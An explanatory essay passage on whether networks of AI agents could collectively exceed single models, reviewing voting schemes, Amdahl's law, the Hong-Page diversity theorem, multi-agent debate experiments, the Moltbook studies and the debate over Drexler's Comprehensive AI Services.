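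For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. They discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process), because such responses tended to come from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without error.

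The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a preliminary test supported this assumption. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system still got these moves right, but a longer or less regular task could include a move on which a wrong answer gets more votes than the right one.

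The puzzle suits the method unusually well. An agent needs to know only the current position and the previous move, so hiding the rest of the history from it does no harm. Each move has exactly one correct answer, so a program can compare votes by checking whether they match. The moves are about equally hard, and the procedure in the prompt determines every one of them. Meyerson and colleagues accept that ordinary code could also solve the puzzle. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (following it), and they tested only execution. Their result shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long plan, but it gives no evidence that a network can find a plan its members couldn't.

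A smaller experiment on multiplication partly tests insight. The agents proposed ways to split each problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. But children learn at school how to break multiplication into parts, and the model's training data presumably contained many examples of that method.

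*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the principle that networks can complete very long tasks if they break them up and cross-check the parts. The analysis behind that principle doesn't cover open debate between agents, because a message there can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

### Sequence, messages and the choice of parts

Voting on each move makes a long task reliable but not fast. MAKER can collect the votes on one move at the same time, but the next agent can't start until it has the new position. At one second per move, the 20-disk puzzle would take 12 days however many agents were available.

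The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this problem in 1967, in an argument about parallel processors. If a fraction q of the work has to happen in sequence and n workers share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

S = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that must be done in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 workers are about 17 times as fast as one, 1,000 are about 20 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast. If the longest chain of dependent steps takes people more than a year, a network whose members work at human speed can't meet the one-year limit in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, however many members it has. Faster members would shorten the thinking, but not the time needed to grow a crop or follow patients in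 a clinical trial.

Communication also adds overhead. If any member may need to consult any other, a network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 channels. Four members have 6, 100 have 4,950, and 10,000 have almost 50 million. Faster messaging shortens each exchange but doesn't reduce the number of channels.

A hierarchy avoids most of these channels. If every member except the head reports to one other, there are only n − 1 channels. If each manager has ten subordinates, four levels below the head are enough for more than 10,000 members. However, a message between the bottoms of two branches may have to pass through eight links. If each link passes it on correctly 99% of the time, about 8% of such messages arrive wrong or not at all. The managers must also identify who needs which information. In a hospital, for example, the pharmacy's software needs to receive news of a patient's new kidney problem,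 but an orchestrator that classifies it as relevant only to the kidney specialist may never send it to the pharmacy.

A network can reduce both costs if it finds a good way to divide the problem, but finding one is sometimes the hardest part. A mathematician who is given the right sequence of intermediate results may find each one routine to prove, because most of the discovery lay in choosing them. Meyerson and colleagues say that how widely their method applies depends on whether some important problems can't be divided into small steps, or take too much computation to divide.

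Aksu proves that no way of dividing problems does better than the original solver when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Real problems are far from a uniform sample, so the proof doesn't rule out gains in practice. It does imply that a division helps only if it fits the structure of the problem. Some member of the network has to recognise that structure, and voting won't help if only a minority do.

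### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors limit what a group can achieve, it might be better to choose members who differ from each other than the best individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). By diversity they mean differences in how solvers represent a problem and try to solve it. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* notes that this isn't necessarily diversity of race, gender or age.

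In Hong and Page's model, a solver starts from one possible solution and either moves to a better one or gets stuck. Members of a group take turns improving the solution until all are stuck. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, in order of increasing value. Solver 1 can move from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can move only from b to c. Solver 1 has the better average result, but a group made up only of its copies will stop at b if it starts at a. Solvers 1 and 2 together reach d from any starting point.

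Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. They assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one solver gets stuck short of it another can make progress, and that one solver performs best on average. They conclude that, from a large enough pool of solvers, a large enough group chosen at random will outperform an equally large group of the best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that this is little more than a restatement of the assumptions. If there is always some solver who can make progress, all the solvers together must reach the best solution, which by assumption the best solver alone sometimes fails to do. She also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

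Thompson's illustration uses six types of solver. A random group of 50 will almost certainly include all six types. In a pool of 10,000 there will be far more than 50 copies of the best type, so "the best 50" are 50 identical solvers. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant. Romaniega shows that with assumptions he considers more realistic, including no copies, a more able group outperforms a more diverse one.

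Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which the theorem doesn't cover. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring and assigned them random values. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 20 and moved forward whenever one of its steps led to a better solution. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced this result but also found that groups with the highest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group, so she attributes the result to randomness.

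The solvers Thompson lists suggest a simpler explanation. Her ten best solvers use only ten different step sizes in total, and three of those solvers use the same three steps in a different order. The random group she prints uses 19 of the 20 possible step sizes. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps helps, so the random group has many more ways to continue. Hong and Page's diversity measure doesn't capture this, because it treats solvers with the same three steps in a different order as completely different. Thompson is right that the simulation doesn't support a general law, but it does show how a group of top performers can waste places on near-duplicates.

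Later work supports a limited version of the claim. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups are more varied than groups of experts when, among other conditions, the problem has many misleading local peaks and there are many possible methods. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

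The theorem fits AI systems better than job applicants in one respect, because an operator can run 50 identical copies of the best program. Unlike Hong and Page's solvers, copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, but they may still get stuck in the same places. This is a good reason to include some weaker members with different methods. But the theorem does little to support the larger argument for a network of specialists, because it assumes that some member can always make progress, which is close to what premises 2 and 4 are supposed to establish.

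### Whether many weaker minds can equal a better one

Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence suggests the objection that a network of weaker minds, whatever its size, cannot equal one mind with deeper insight. No organisation of chimpanzees, however large, would develop calculus, and some ideas may be out of reach for people or today's AI systems in the same way.

Suppose that a problem needs one key idea, that a member working alone finds it with probability q, and that the network can recognise the idea when it appears. Then n independent attempts find it with probability

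P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. If q is one in a trillion, a network that makes a million attempts a day would need about 2,700 years on average to succeed. If q is zero, as it presumably is for chimpanzees attempting calculus, more attempts make no difference. So the objection holds for some of the problems that a typical member fails to solve, but not all of them.

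The network must also be able to recognise the idea. A majority vote would reject an idea that occurs to only one member in a thousand. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof whether or not anybody expected it to work, and tests can do something similar for software. In strategy or philosophy, recognising a deep idea may take nearly as much understanding as having it.

The best reply to the objection is that many great insights are made of smaller ones. Suppose a solution needs ten ideas in sequence, and a member has a one in ten chance of finding each idea on any attempt. If a single attempt has to produce all ten, success takes ten billion attempts on average. If members can confirm each idea before they look for the next, the average is 100. Science has made much of its progress this way, and no physicist could have worked out modern physics alone from nothing. The reply fails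 where partial progress looks like failure, or where somebody has to consider all ten ideas together to see the value of any of them.

Bostrom's argument about indirect reach is another reply, but it applies only if the members are already capable enough to design better minds. A million chimpanzees could not do this, and nobody knows how capable the members would have to be.

Research on groups suggests that what helps them perform well depends on the type of problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity more important than ability when groups estimate a quantity, and ability more important on hard technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may do no better on complex problems when it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right. These findings come from people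 and simulations, so they may not apply to AI systems, but a group that can't recognise a good answer gains little from adding members.

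## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

For Li and colleagues, beating the best member is what counts as collective intelligence. They write the condition as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is agent i's result on task x when it works alone, g is the group's result, and I is the way the members interact.

The condition doesn't account for the amount of computing used. If five agents discuss a question for three rounds, the operator runs the model 15 times. The group may beat a single answer because of the discussion or only because of the extra computing, since one model also improves when it reasons for longer, or answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to give the single agent at least as much computing as the group, which many experiments haven't done.

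### Gains that disappear in a fairer comparison

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of groups of language models. Five of the studies compared their groups both with a single answer and with several independent answers combined without discussion, for example by majority vote. The group beat the single answer in 123 of 318 such pairs of comparisons. In 53 of those 123, it did not beat the combined answers.

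Figures from Choi and colleagues, one of the nine, show how this happens. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate 74.7%. Debate therefore appears to help when compared with a single answer, but voting without debate was more accurate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for deciding whether a group of agents improves on a single agent. The group's result counts as a gain only if it beats a single-agent method that used at least as many resources. A gain is ruled out if a single-agent method did as well with no more resources. By this rule, 51 of the 516 group setups in the nine studies showed a gain and 356 didn't. The published figures for the other 109 are inconclusive.

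These counts are weak evidence of how often groups help in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that they are not a random sample. Most of the 53 leads that disappeared were also small enough to have been noise. However, researchers who introduce a method may judge it too favourably. One method's inventors reported a gain of 8.9 percentage points over their own baselines, but a later audit found a loss of 2.4 points.

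### Which tasks gained and which lost

Even with a fair comparison, an average over many tasks can be misleading, because the effect of adding agents depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests of practical work. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to each other.

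| Test | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks with many tools) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
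| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average across the six tests, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The small differences for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each setup attempted only 20 tasks from these tests.

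The finance tasks divide naturally into parts, much like the four-agent financial report that Tomašev and colleagues describe. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't search widely enough. In the centralised team, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages, although the task takes only three steps.

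Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, though there were exceptions in both directions. The decentralised team gained on WorkBench, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and the centralised team lost on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%. Still, the pattern suggests that teams of a given model help most on work that the model usually fails. A superintelligent network would have to prove itself on exactly such work, so the finding doesn't count against the idea of one. However, newer models could erase a team's advantage on any particular test.

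Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the agents' records, using the extra work that coordination failures caused. However, the teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor no longer had a statistically significant effect on performance.

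The finance result clearly meets Li and colleagues' condition, since each team ran on the same model as the single agent it beat. It is less clear whether the teams would still win if both used the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of working rounds, but they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, with centralised teams using almost four times as many. The extra tokens probably don't explain the whole gain, because teams did much worse than single agents in PlanCraft with the same extra tokens, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain they explain.

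Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is the company's own account of a research product in which a lead agent sends several subagents to search at the same time. According to ZenML's summary, *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. However, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The summary doesn't compare the team's token use with the single agent's, so it is again unknown how much of the gain came from teamwork.

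That share matters for whether larger networks would keep improving, because coordinating more agents also takes more work. It may not matter to a customer, who gets better answers either way. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, on web development tasks, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with each additional one.

### One agent against several on the same budget

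In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled token use more directly. They capped the number of "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while reasoning, and gave one agent the same cap as a whole team. Answering the test questions required linking several facts, such as a film's director and that director's birthplace. They tested four models, each alone and in five kinds of team, including a sequence of agents that each took one step, a debate, and a group of independent agents with a judge.

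With a cap of 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the five kinds of team averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. A cap of 100 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason, was the only one at which most kinds of team did clearly better than single agents.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

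Here Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can read, and M is the set of messages the team's members pass on. I(Y; C) measures how much information C contains about Y. The members write their messages from C, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does. They may contain less, because a summary can leave out a detail that matters.

The theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models often miss things in a long or confusing text. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random tokens. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the sequence of agents did better. Splitting up the work can therefore help when the text is too noisy for one agent to follow. The theorem also assumes that the single agent has all the information, which may not be true in a network with several owners.

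On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the sequence of agents were both right on 265, only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the sequence was right on another 72. The single agent therefore scored 33% and the sequence 29%. A judge who always knew which of them was right would have scored 39%, so combining the two could have improved accuracy if somebody could recognise the better answer.

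Comparing methods at a fixed budget shows which uses tokens more efficiently, but for the superintelligence argument it matters more whether groups keep improving after a single agent has stopped. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens improved the single agents' average only from 41.8% to 42.6%, while the independent agents with a judge rose from 33.3% to 42.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison, some teams ended slightly ahead of the single agent. Debate scored 45.8% on the harder of the two tests and the single agent 42.8%, though Tran and Kiela don't treat such differences as statistically reliable. The experiments didn't use large enough budgets to show whether teams would pull ahead or level off as the single agent did.

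The experiments also leave out tools, which many practical teams depend on. The budget was only a cap, so the single agent and the team didn't necessarily use the same amount. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequence of agents wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single agent and still did worse.

### How discussion can make a group worse

Choi and colleagues' result, in which agents did worse after a debate than a simple vote would have done before it, needs some explanation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the expected share afterwards is

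p + (1 − p)a − pb

Over many rounds, this share moves towards a/(a + b), which is 75% if a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. With these values, agents that start 60% right improve to 66% after one round, but agents that start 90% right fall to 84%. The same kind of discussion can therefore help weak agents and hurt strong ones, which fits the tendency Kim and colleagues found. In this model, a and b stay fixed, but in reality an agent is probably more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with it.

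Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, for three rounds each. Every agent had to reread the others' messages, so one debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. The debates reached the right answer on 56.7% of questions, while a vote among independent answers using a similar number of tokens was right on about 58.1%. The difference is well within the margin of error.

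The debate did make the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. After debating, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, whereas five independent answers agreed on a wrong one for only 2.4%. This is a danger in practice because people will naturally trust an answer that five agents agree on.

In a further test, combining Llama with a model from another developer lowered the correlation between the agents' errors by 0.175, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote by only 0.3 percentage points. The gain was small even though the mathematics of voting suggests that using different models should help with shared errors. This was an exploratory test with two small models, so it doesn't show that variety is useless.

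### When each agent holds part of the evidence

If every agent receives the same information, their messages can't add to it. Discussion should help more when the information is divided among them. In an extreme case, three agents each hold a random bit (a 0 or a 1) and must say whether the number of ones is odd. They can be certain of the answer if they combine all three bits, but any two bits give no information about it.

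Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a more realistic version of this. Five agents had to choose between four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. A single agent that saw all ten facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and used 30 times as many tokens as the single agent.

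Debate still did much better than voting. When 30 agents with partial information voted without discussion, using about as much compute as the debate, they were right only 1% of the time, because the facts they all shared misled most of them. But it isn't clear that the content of the debate messages helped. When agents instead received messages about other questions, accuracy was 24.8%, although this version used more tokens.

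The agents mostly failed to tell each other what they knew. All of them mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. An agent that had named the wrong candidate changed its mind only 4.4% of the time when all the others had named the same one. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small reasoning model, did no better. It always chose the right candidate when it had all the facts but never did when the facts were divided among agents, and its agents put 94% of their text into private reasoning. These results are discouraging for networks with several owners, where no member sees everything either. Larger models may well share information better, and telling agents to list every private fact before discussing the candidates might solve much of the problem.

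Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names two other conditions under which communication can help: the agents make different mistakes, or an outside check, such as a program that tests code, accepts good changes and rejects bad ones. In a small trial of the second condition, with 80 Python problems divided between agents, communication improved results by 8.7 percentage points compared with irrelevant messages. The margin of error ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 18.8, so the gain is plausible but unproven.

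These failures fit a classification that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, it lists 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They report a kappa score of 0.88 for agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The PlanCraft team's needless division of work would count as poor specification, and agents' failure to share private facts would count as misalignment between them. A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss both problems, because neither comes from an agent's own lack of ability.

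### Moltbook

The experiments so far used small teams that a researcher had set up. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, let researchers study a very large population that nobody directs. Its agents post, comment and vote on each other's contributions. Li and colleagues put the number of agents at more than two million and tested whether collective intelligence had appeared there by itself. They posted tasks from accounts that looked like ordinary members' and waited for replies.

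The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Li and colleagues couldn't test every agent alone, so they used two models that often power Moltbook's agents as stand-ins for the best agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. On Moltbook, about four questions (0.19%) received at least one comment containing the right answer.

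Almost all of that gap arises because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, Claude got seven right, GPT-5.2 got five, and the commenters got four. Judged as a whole, the discussions reached the right answer on three. These numbers are too small to show that discussion made the agents worse, but they don't suggest that it made them better. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

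Li and colleagues also tested whether the comments were useful as hints. They removed those that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better with them, five did worse and one stayed the same, and no score changed by more than four questions.

An easier task tested whether agents would combine information from several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and comments from other test accounts supplied the number of games per year and points per game. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no replies from ordinary agents. The other 10 drew 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. Unlike the agents in the test with four candidates, these agents could read all the facts in one place and didn't have to rely on each other to disclose them.

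In the easiest task, counting, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 posts, 35 received no replies. The other 15 received 17 replies, only six of which continued the sequence correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, and their results support this well. The results are much weaker evidence about what a network could do if its members had a reason to answer, because Moltbook's agents had no duty to reply and gained nothing from being right. The study compared Moltbook with single models rather than with a human forum, where strangers might also ignore a request to count.

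Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, looked for the cause in the pattern of connections between agents. Their data cover January to March 2026, when Moltbook had 1.6 million registered agents, of which 174,458 posted or commented. They report that 93.5% of posts received no replies. When discussions occurred, a few very active agents usually dominated, and the others commented without engaging with each other.

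Lu and colleagues measure this with a score that equals 1 when all participants in a discussion are equally active across the platform, and falls towards 0 when one is far more active than the rest. Moltbook scored 0.413, and people in face-to-face contact at a conference scored 0.691. Reddit, a forum like Moltbook, scored 0.524, so part of the difference probably comes from the format. The researchers also flagged 66.1% of active accounts as probable puppets under coordinated control, so Moltbook may contain far fewer independent agents than its membership suggests.

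Some researchers argue that a society of AI agents is limited by how its agents are connected, not by their intelligence. Their evidence is mixed. In one experiment, agents running on 22 different models discussed whether to adopt a rule requiring them to state their confidence and number their points in technical discussions. The equality score hardly varied between models, but this was bound to happen, since the score depends on who takes part in each discussion and not on what they write. Adoption of the rule varied enormously. Under identical conditions, almost none of the agents running on GLM-5 adopted it and almost all of those running on GPT-5.4 did, which looks like good evidence that the choice of model matters.

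A simulation with 100 much simpler agents also gives limited support. When 5% of the agents started with a new convention, it spread to about 91% if they met in pairs, but stayed below 2% if they met in groups of three or five and mostly followed the majority. When 15% started with it, it spread to about 97% in groups of three. Groups can thus change suddenly once enough members agree, but they need more initial adopters than pairs do. This gives little reason to think that more group discussion would fix Moltbook. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the spread of conventions, not problem-solving, and that studying a single platform can't show whether the agents or Moltbook's design caused the pattern.

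### Human groups and "collective stupidity"

Both Moltbook studies draw on research about human groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups a range of tasks. According to Li and colleagues' summary, a single factor predicted how well a group would do across the tasks, much as IQ does for individuals. This factor depended more on how sensitive members were to each other, and how they interacted, than on their individual ability. Lu and colleagues emphasise that groups did better when members took equal turns in conversation.

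Other psychologists have disputed this. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta concluded from their own experiments that members' individual IQs explained most of the difference between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues defended the group factor in a 2021 analysis of many studies, and again found that how a group collaborates matters more than its members' individual skill.

Woolley's factor compares groups with other groups, so a group could score high on it and still do worse than its best member. Her result therefore doesn't show that groups pass the test in this section. In groups of AI agents, Kim and colleagues found that a more capable model improved results in every arrangement they tried. This is closer to Bates and Gupta's view, although the best arrangement still depended on the task.

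Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to repeat the success of human groups. They see Moltbook as an "embryonic" glimpse of that future and regard conflict between agents as a resource. Petter Holme, a network scientist, objected in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He argues that human groups also have mechanisms that make them stupider, and he gives the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't really scale.

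Holme suggests that the two forces may now be roughly in balance. If so, a surplus of collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that AI models learn from, but neither people nor groups of AI agents would get much further. He doesn't claim to know that this is true, and he advises finding out before building more. He also advises against continuing to argue from analogies with human society, though he admits that his own argument uses one.

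The experiments give some support to both sides. The debates in which five agents agreed on a wrong answer after only three rounds of conversation are a good example of what Holme means by collective stupidity. The gains in financial analysis show that groups can also improve results when the work divides well and is coordinated.

Evans and colleagues could also point out that Moltbook lacks the institutions they consider essential. They want builders to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, with defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. It shouldn't matter much which agent fills a role, as long as it can do the job. Researchers could test this on a similar platform by assigning some agents to answer questions and others to check the answers. They could then post the same 2,158 questions and compare the result with what the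 best model achieves alone on the same budget.

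## Whether the members would be specialists or general models

Most of the teams in these experiments contained no real specialists. Genewein and colleagues observe that a "specialist" in today's AI collectives is often a general model with its own prompt. This complicates premise 2, which holds that developers can build a good specialist for every bounded task. Perhaps they can, but they have little reason to if one general model already does every job.

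### Barnett's revision of CAIS

Drexler published his report in January 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that the report therefore missed foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Barnett had taken CAIS to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks to automate, though he allows that Drexler may not have intended this. That approach made sense when training was cheap, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes 10^25 arithmetic operations.

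Barnett illustrates the difference with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but the next nine add only $9 billion in total. Automation then arrives all at once. Barnett accepts that the real change could be smoother, because models became more general gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

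Barnett still expects specialists, but for a different reason. General models cost more to run, so after adapting one to a task, a developer will want to compress it as far as the task allows. A translation model could be small, while an AI chief executive might need to be more general than any person. On this view, the number of specialists depends on running costs and hardly at all on whether general ability is possible.

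He also expects only a few firms to supply the underlying models, because the fixed cost is high. Most specialists would then be derived from a few general models and could inherit their faults. Voting and cross-checking help only to the extent that members make different mistakes, so shared faults would weaken the network in a way that Drexler's original picture did not include.

### Ngo and Gwern on the pressure towards unified agents

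Richard Ngo (2019) raised a different objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the text. He accepted modules in general, since the brain has parts too, but objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, each module's job. He expected developers to get better results if they left the division to training. The translation system that Drexler cited fits this objection rather well, because its division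 of labour emerged during training.

Ngo also pointed out that people do most of their work with largely the same faculties. If many services need the same abilities, putting those abilities in one system is probably more efficient. He has largely been right about this in the case of language models. He was less accurate about the source of general ability, because he gave weight to the idea that it would come from training agents in simulated worlds, but language models acquired much of theirs by predicting text.

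The two men disagreed less about the near future. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He thought unified agents would overtake the services later, because the agents' internal structure would be more efficient.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a related argument before CAIS in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool in his sense only supplies answers, and a person decides what to do with them. He argued that agents would beat tools commercially because nobody has to approve each step. He also argued that agents would be better at finding answers, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

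Developers have since moved a long way in this direction. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year the later stages of training, which often consist of synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning (training by reward), have started to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. But an agent can still be a specialist, such as one that only books flights, so Gwern's argument counts more against services that wait passively for instructions than against specialists.

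### Drexler's reply

Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He admitted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated, but he thought the report's abstract model still fitted well. By his definition, a general model that translates for one client and writes code for another provides two services. Drexler added that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can turn a general model into a specialist with further training or just a prompt.

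He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that packing so many functions into one system would be too complex, though he didn't think they defeated it. He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer a single powerful agent to a structure of task-focused ones. He expected the most versatile services to coordinate other models and gradually become functionally equivalent to general agents that serve people's intentions.

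This is a reasonable defence of CAIS as a description of the AI industry, but it gives much less support to the claim that a network can be general when none of its members is. If a general model with a narrow job counts as a specialist, premise 2 is easy to satisfy, but every member already has the network's generality.

### What cheaper models save

The remaining case for specialists is economic. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated, without a trial, that small models could replace larger ones in 40% to 70% of the model calls in three open-source agent systems.

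A router exploits the price gap by sending only hard tasks to the expensive model. If C is the cost of using the expensive model for everything, h is the share of that cost due to hard tasks, and the small model is k times cheaper, the bill becomes

hC + (1 − h)C/k

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a current value for C. In October, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices for outside customers. If hard tasks account for 40% of this and a small model does the easy ones at a tenth of the cost, the bill falls to $1,104, with $960 for the hard tasks and $144 for the easy ones. A small model that costs a thirtieth as much reduces the bill only to $1,008, and a free one to $960. The saving depends mostly on how much of the work is hard. Hard tasks also tend to need more computing, and if they account for 80% of the original cost, the bill is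 still $1,968 with the small model at a tenth of the cost.

The calculation leaves out the router, the checks and the mistakes. The operator can avoid guessing which tasks are hard by trying the small model first and passing on the tasks it fails. In the original example, this raises the bill to $1,200 plus the cost of checking. It works only if a person or a program can recognise the failures.

OpenAI's researchers don't behave as if such savings mattered much. Their median usage rose 62% in one month, and usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. In separate questions about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, their median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. But they work for the company that makes the models, and a business that sorts a million invoices a month would probably care more about the savings.

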